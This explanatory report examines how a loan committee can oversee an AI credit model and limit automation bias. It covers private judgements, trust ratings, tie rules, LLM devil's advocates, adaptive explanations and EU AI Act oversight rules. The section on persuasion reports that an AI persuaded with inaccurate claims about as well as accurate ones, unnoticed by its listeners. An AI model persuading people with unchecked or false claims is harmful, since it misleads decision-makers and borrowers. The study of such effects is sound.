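If members see the model's output before they have read the file, nobody can tell afterwards whether those who agree with it reached the same view independently or copied it. To prevent this, each member can read the file alone and write down a decision, an estimated chance of default and the main reason. Once all three entries are in, a form locks them and reveals the output, and the members then discuss the case.

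The locked entries give the committee three judgements that the model has not influenced. In the earlier example, members copied a 70% accurate model on half the files, which lowered the majority's accuracy by about four percentage points. The entries also record the first views that the committee needs to calculate its over-reliance and under-reliance.

The main drawback is reading time. If the committee handles 40 files a month and each takes 20 minutes, one reader needs about 13 hours and three readers need 40. The bank could reduce this by requiring private judgements only on a random quarter of the files, as long as it chooses them before anyone sees the model's outputs. A sample is enough to measure how the committee uses the model, but it leaves the other files without the protection of private judgements.

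In the experiments on logic puzzles, essays and travel routes, every group gave private answers first, so these experiments can't show what effect this had. Comparing the puzzle teams with the COMPAS groups, who gave no private answers, can't show it either, because the tasks differed too much.

Writing down private judgements first also doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI later. Most of the teachers who first ranked the essays differently from the AI still adopted its ranking. A member who has written down an answer may also defend it when the model is right. The committee should therefore check for both kinds of error after it introduces the step.

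### Trust ratings revealed together

In an ordinary meeting, the first person to give an opinion of the model can influence everyone who speaks afterwards. Suppose three members privately expect the model to be right on nine, five and four out of ten files of a given kind, and each later speaker moves halfway towards the average of the estimates already given.

If the enthusiast speaks first and the sceptic last, the stated ratings are 9, 7 and 6, with a mean of 7.3. In the reverse order, they are 4, 4.5 and about 6.6, with a mean of 5.0. The members know the same things in both meetings, but the committee appears to trust the model much more in the first. If the members write their ratings down and reveal them together, the order has no effect and the mean is 6.

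The question should be specific enough that the answers can be checked. "Of ten self-employed applicants, on how many would the model be right?" is better than "How much do you trust the model?" because members answer with an estimate that the bank can later compare with outcomes, rather than a general feeling. Next to the estimate, each member writes how many such outcomes they have seen. The members with the highest and lowest estimates then explain theirs, and everyone may revise once. In further rounds, members would count the same evidence repeatedly.

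This rating exercise takes a few minutes, and doing it once a quarter and after any conspicuous failure would probably be enough. A junior analyst may be uncomfortable giving a 3 when the chair has given a 9. Anonymous ratings would help, but they would also hide whether the 3 came from someone who has seen a hundred cases or only one.

The drone experiment gives little reason to expect that revealing ratings together improves decisions, because it had no control group and did not compare simultaneous ratings with ratings given in turn. The stronger argument for revealing ratings together is that it exposes disagreements the committee can then investigate.

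### A shared record by kind of case

People who tell stories about the model rarely say how many cases they are drawing on, but the group can find that number in a shared record. Each file gets one row with the kind of applicant, the members' first views, the model's output, the group's decision, the model version and, eventually, the outcome. Before the group discusses a self-employed applicant, the chair can look up how the model has done on earlier ones.

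Splitting the record by kind of case makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases in each category. If the model was right on 18 of 20 self-employed applicants, a standard 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%, compared with about 85% to 93% if it was right on 180 of 200. The committee should therefore choose a few broad categories in advance, rather than search through dozens for one where the model happens to look bad, and display the number of cases beside each percentage.

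A bank has a further difficulty, because it learns the outcomes only of loans it grants. Suppose the model predicts repayment for 70 applicants and default for 30, and the committee follows it every time. If 63 of the 70 repay, the model was right in 90% of the cases with known outcomes. The bank cannot tell how often the model was right about the 30 refused applicants, some of whom might have repaid.

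The bank could fill this gap by lending to a few applicants whom it would normally refuse, chosen at random, but the information is expensive. With the earlier figures, a loan earns $4,000 if the borrower repays and loses $20,000 on a default. If the model's 56% chance of default is correct for such applicants, the expected loss on each loan is

0.56 × 20,000 − 0.44 × 4,000 = $9,440

Ten of these loans would cost the bank about $94,000 on average and would still give only a rough estimate. Lending to people who are likely to default may also harm them. Looking at borrowers the bank accepted against the model's recommendation is cheaper but slower, and those borrowers are not a random sample either.

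There is some evidence that information about reliability affects individual users. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved the calibration of users' confidence in it but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study they also describe, people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. Neither result shows how a committee would use a shared record. The 1994 result also suggests that members could learn the right percentage and still vote as before.

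### A tie rule fixed in advance

Much of the extra reliance in the COMPAS experiment could have come from pairs who settled their disagreements by following the output. A group that has not discussed how to break ties is likely to use the prediction because it is already on the screen. A committee can prevent this by deciding how to break ties before it sees any outputs.

The best rule depends on how accurate the system is. The table shows the results of applying three rules to independent pairs, using the rates at which individuals followed COMPAS (63% of right outputs and 53% of wrong ones). The calculation assumes that those rates would stay the same if the system's accuracy changed.

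| System's accuracy | Pair is right if ties go to the output | Pair is right if ties go against it | Pair is right if a coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 59% | 53% |
| 57% | 59% | 54% | 56% |
| 90% | 80% | 43% | 61% |

When a group is evenly split between two possible answers, letting the system break the tie beats a coin toss whenever the system is right on more than half of such tied cases. It is a mistake to use the system this way on a kind of case where its record is unknown or poor.

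The rule for ties should consider losses as well as accuracy, since a default costs the bank five times what a good loan earns. The committee might refuse all tied applications, though this would turn away some good applicants. It might also accept some delay and send them to a second reader, much as the film-review participants could request a second opinion. The rule should also cover abstentions, because a committee of three has only two votes when the chair abstains.

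A tie rule is easy to adopt, but it can become a way to avoid responsibility. A chair who abstains on every awkward file is using the rule to avoid decisions that the bank pays the chair to make. The minutes should therefore mark each decision that the tie rule settled, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence that the group trusted the model.

The COMPAS experiment did not assign groups to different tie rules, and the essay experiment had every group use majority vote. The case for fixing a rule in advance therefore rests on arithmetic and a few groups' chat messages, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of groups with different rules.

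### An artificial devil's advocate

A devil's advocate tests a group's favoured position by arguing against it. Groups use the role to avoid settling too early on one view. However, a person in the role may argue without conviction and worry about being disliked. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, therefore gave the role to GPT-3.5, a large language model.

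Their experiment had 350 online participants in 120 groups. Every group started with three members, though some lost one. The task was again to predict reoffending, but the predictions came from a new model called RiskComp. The researchers deliberately biased RiskComp by removing from its training data Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier non-juvenile crimes. On test data, it was right 66% of the time overall and 48% of the time for the kind of defendants they had removed.

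Participants first practised alone on eight cases and learnt each outcome. RiskComp was right on six of them, which gave people reason to expect 75% accuracy. None of the practice cases involved the kind of defendant missing from RiskComp's training data, but two of the eight cases the groups then judged did. RiskComp was right on 37.5% of the cases of that kind and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall. A practice record sorted by kind of case would have shown participants that they had no results for the kind of defendant on which RiskComp did worst.

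For each case, members made a private prediction, saw RiskComp's prediction, discussed the case in a text chat and then made a final prediction. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision. Chiang and colleagues compared groups that had no advocate with groups that had one of four advocates.

| What the advocate opposed | When it wrote | Groups | Accuracy compared with no advocate |
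|---|---|---|---|
| No advocate | – | 24 | – |
| RiskComp's prediction | Only at the start | 28 | No significant difference |
| The members' first majority | Only at the start | 23 | No significant difference |
| RiskComp's prediction | Throughout the discussion | 28 | Significantly higher |
| The members' first majority | Throughout the discussion | 17 | No significant difference |

The advocates that wrote only at the start posed three short challenges, each under 20 words. The interactive advocates checked every message members sent. If a message argued for the position the advocate opposed, GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence or two questioning that argument.

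The interactive advocate that opposed RiskComp raised standardised accuracy by 0.135 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). This measure compares a group's accuracy with that of other groups on the same case, in standard deviations. Because each answer is either right or wrong, one standard deviation is at most about 50 percentage points. The gain is therefore at most about seven points, or roughly half a case in eight. By the same conversion, the interval runs from almost zero to about 13 points.

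This is weak evidence. If none of the four advocates had any effect, four independent comparisons would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05. That figure is approximate here because the comparisons shared one set of control groups. A common correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

The pattern of results is also discouraging. The advocate was meant to make groups examine RiskComp's mistakes, yet no version significantly reduced reliance on wrong outputs. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendant that RiskComp's training data had covered, and the gain on those cases alone narrowly missed significance (0.122, p = 0.069). One version that opposed RiskComp seemed to make groups accept more of RiskComp's correct outputs, although this could also be chance (p = 0.062).

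One reason may be that the advocate had no information about what was wrong with RiskComp. Chiang and colleagues gave the advocate the prediction and the defendant's profile, but nothing about the training data. It opposed right and wrong predictions alike, so an objection by itself was not evidence of an error. Its objections could help only if their content led members to notice something in the profile.

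More discussion may also explain the gain, since groups with the successful advocate wrote about 198 more words than groups without one. The experiment had no groups that were only reminded to keep talking, so it cannot show whether the gain required an opponent.

Members of groups with the successful advocate also rated their teammates' information lower for precision (3.94 out of 5, against 4.39 in groups without an advocate) and usefulness (3.82, against 4.41), even though their groups were the most accurate. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument caused some discomfort. This matters little for strangers who meet once, but members of a standing committee who think less of one another's contributions may also give less weight to one another's reports about the model.

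Some of the friction arose because the advocate repeated arguments and asked about facts that were not in the profile. One member responded, "Let the devil dance by its own." But the advocate also corrected a misreading of a defendant's age and, without being programmed to do so, invited quiet members to speak.

A loan committee using an advocate could improve on this design by giving the advocate the shared record, to allow objections such as "the model has been right on only three of ten applicants like this one". It could also use the advocate only on files where the record is poor or empty. Both changes make sense, but the experiment did not test either.

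### Newer models in group discussions

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up with a newer model, though it is not a replication. It studied 138 groups of three strangers who chose the best of three candidates for a university post. Every member knew six facts about each candidate, four that the whole group knew and two that the other members did not. Each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

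In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it rated an intervention as helpful enough. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when agreement came quickly. It had no access to the facts about the candidates. In half of these groups it wrote to everyone, and in the other half each member had a private facilitator.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%), compared with 26 of the 46 with a shared facilitator (56.5%) and 26 of the 46 with private ones. This effect is much larger than the one in the earlier devil's advocate experiment, and is stronger evidence that a language model can improve a group's discussion.

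The experiment provides less evidence about trust, because the groups had no AI recommendation to accept or reject and so could not over-rely on one. Most participants received a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The measure also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in groups with a facilitator. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already favored the best candidate. That part of the improvement would not change the decision of a committee that decides by majority.

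An AI devil's advocate may still be valuable to a member who disagrees with more senior colleagues. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said the advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another saw no point in the extra effort if the decision came out the same. These are two participants' impressions, and they don't establish whether the advocate improved decisions.

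### Whether a challenger persuades when it is wrong

GPT-3.5 was a weak debater by current standards. A stronger model might be better at exposing a mistake, but it might also be better at talking a committee out of a correct decision. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about the second possibility.

The four experiments included almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted one to one with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The AI changed opinions more than any class of human persuader. Its lead over elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues and then practised against it was 4.1 percentage points. In the fourth experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional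 canvassers at raising donations to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

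The most troubling result for a committee is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were also barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions on policy in private chats. A loan, by contrast, has an eventual outcome, and the analyst can check a claim against the file. But the results undermine the assumption that a bad objection won't convince anyone.

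The bank can test this on old files whose outcomes it knows. It would switch the challenger on for a random half of the files and count right and wrong outputs separately. The table shows two possible results, with invented rates, for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Challenger | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 72% |
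| Persuades mainly when the output is wrong | 85% | 40% | 77.5% |
| Persuades equally in both cases | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Both challengers reduce over-reliance by the same amount. A bank that measured only how often the committee resisted wrong outputs would think them equally good, although the committee makes much worse decisions with the second challenger than with none.

Limiting the length of each message is a sensible precaution. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this would make the challenger less overwhelming, though an AI under such a limit still matched coached debaters. It would also give the analyst a realistic chance to check each claim.

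### Adjusting what the system shows

An assistant could instead adjust to each user's trust, offering more support for its answer to someone who trusts it too little and raising doubts with someone who trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this on laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms, all of whom worked alone.

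Each participant solved 30 problems. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and learnt which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This rating predicted how they responded to the AI on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong AI diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

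The adaptive assistant added a supporting explanation when trust was below 5 and a counter-explanation, giving reasons its answer might be wrong, when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model, under-reliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%. Always showing either kind of explanation generally helped less. A compulsory ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance at high trust, but a false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help at low trust.

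These comparisons cover only problems on which trust was low or high, and an explanation on one problem can change a participant's trust on the next. The low-trust and high-trust categories may therefore include somewhat different people and problems for the adaptive assistant than for the ordinary one. Each condition also had only 20 or 30 participants.

The method is harder to apply when several people share one screen. Suppose the analyst's trust is 3, the chair's is 6 and the data scientist's is 9. The mean is 6, so an assistant that responded to the average would do nothing. A supporting explanation might help the analyst but raise the data scientist's trust further, and a counter-explanation might help the data scientist but lower the analyst's trust further.

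The assistant could show each member something different on a private screen. The experiment by Córdova and colleagues suggests that people can work with private messages, since groups with private facilitators were as accurate as groups with a shared one. But participants rated the private facilitators lower on seven of eight questions, and one disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member". On a loan committee, if the analyst saw the reasons for the prediction and the data scientist saw the reasons against it, each would argue from those reasons and might suspect that the other had misread the explanation. The bank would have to tell members that their explanations differed and show everyone both before the vote. By then, the adjustments may have partly cancelled out.

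A trust rating of 9 isn't necessarily too high. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may do less harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. With a shared record, the assistant could respond to the gap between a member's trust and the model's reliability on that kind of case. If the model has been right about nine in ten salaried applicants, only the analyst and the chair need reassurance. If it has been right about three in ten self-employed applicants, the data scientist and the chair need reasons to doubt it. The assistant would then have to adjust members' trust in opposite directions only when the record falls between their ratings.

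This version would still need ratings from members. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each interaction, their estimates correlated at about 0.5 at best with what participants reported, and were poor at detecting low or high trust. Their participants also learnt the right answer within seconds, whereas a loan committee has to wait years, so its members may adjust their trust mainly in response to one another.

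### A recorded procedure for disputed explanations

When members disagree about an explanation, they may be answering different questions, or may defer to whoever is most senior. A short written procedure can catch both problems. Each member writes one sentence on what the explanation shows, says whether that claim is about the model, the borrower or the justification for refusing the loan, and names a result that would prove it wrong. The committee then checks each claim against suitable evidence, such as rerunning the model with changed inputs for a claim about the model, or repayment records for a claim about borrowers.

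In the nurse's case, the entry might begin with the analyst's claim that the model treats him like any other new hire, followed by her prediction and the result of the changed-input test. If the result contradicted her prediction, the committee would record that the claim was wrong, that the default rate among newly qualified nurses is still uncertain, and that the chair will decide whether to lend. The chair would then add the reason for the decision, which should match the one in the letter to the nurse.

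This may take a quarter of an hour, so the committee should reserve it for disputes that could change the decision or the letter. After a year, the entries would show whose claims about the model tend to hold up when tested and how often the committee adopted the senior member's reading before it had evidence. Members may write for a future auditor and keep their real doubts to themselves. The support for the procedure comes from argument, but it would be easy to test by having only some committees use it.

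### Reviewing trust over time

Committees and models both change over time. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for managing trust through repeated cycles of work. Each cycle begins with the characteristics of the people, the technology and the setting. Team processes such as planning, monitoring and handling conflict turn these into trust, which affects outputs such as reliance and performance. Those outputs become inputs to the next cycle.

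A loan committee could treat each quarter as a cycle, then compare members' ratings with the shared record at the end and decide whether to change its procedures. McGrath and colleagues expect explanations to matter more while a team is still getting to know a system, so a procedure that helps in the first year may be unnecessary in the third. Their framework for people who work with an AI teammate is a theoretical proposal with no experiment to support it, and it is more useful for deciding what to monitor than for choosing a remedy.

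### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article does not require a loan committee to vote privately or set a rule for ties. Awareness also offers only modest protection, because a member who knows about automation bias may still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong.

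The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

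A second check catches more false matches when the two checkers judge separately. Suppose each checker would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will confirm 4% of false matches. If the second checker copies the first checker's answer half of the time, both will confirm 12%. Two signatures on a form don't show whether the second checker copied the first.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

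### The options compared

| Option | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private judgements before the output and discussion | Copying the output or one another | Every member must read the file | Groups used it in several experiments, but without a comparison that isolates its effect |
| Trust ratings revealed together | Influence of the first or loudest speaker | A few minutes, and possible discomfort for junior members | Indirect: pairs exchanged ratings in the drone experiment, with no control group |
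| Shared record by kind of case | Hearsay, and trust based on an overall average | Upkeep, slow outcomes and no outcomes for refused loans | Individuals only, for information about reliability |
| Tie rule fixed in advance | Using the output to settle disagreements by default | Delay or lost loans, depending on the rule | Arithmetic and chat logs, with no comparison of rules |
| Interactive devil's advocate against the AI | Accepting the output without examining it | Longer discussions and lower opinions of teammates | Groups: a small gain in accuracy (p = 0.047) and no significant fall in over-reliance |
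| AI facilitator | Failure to pool what members know | Possible dependence on the facilitator | Groups: a large gain, but with no AI recommendation to judge |
| Explanations that adapt to trust | Trust that is too low or too high | Repeated ratings, and conflicting needs within a group | Individuals only |
| Recorded procedure for disputed explanations | Confused questions and deference to rank | About 15 minutes per dispute | Argument only |
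| CHAI-T review cycle | Procedures that no longer suit the team or system | Regular monitoring | Theory only |
| Separate verification by two people | Acting on one person's mistaken confirmation | A second trained checker | A legal requirement for remote biometric identification; the benefit here is arithmetic |
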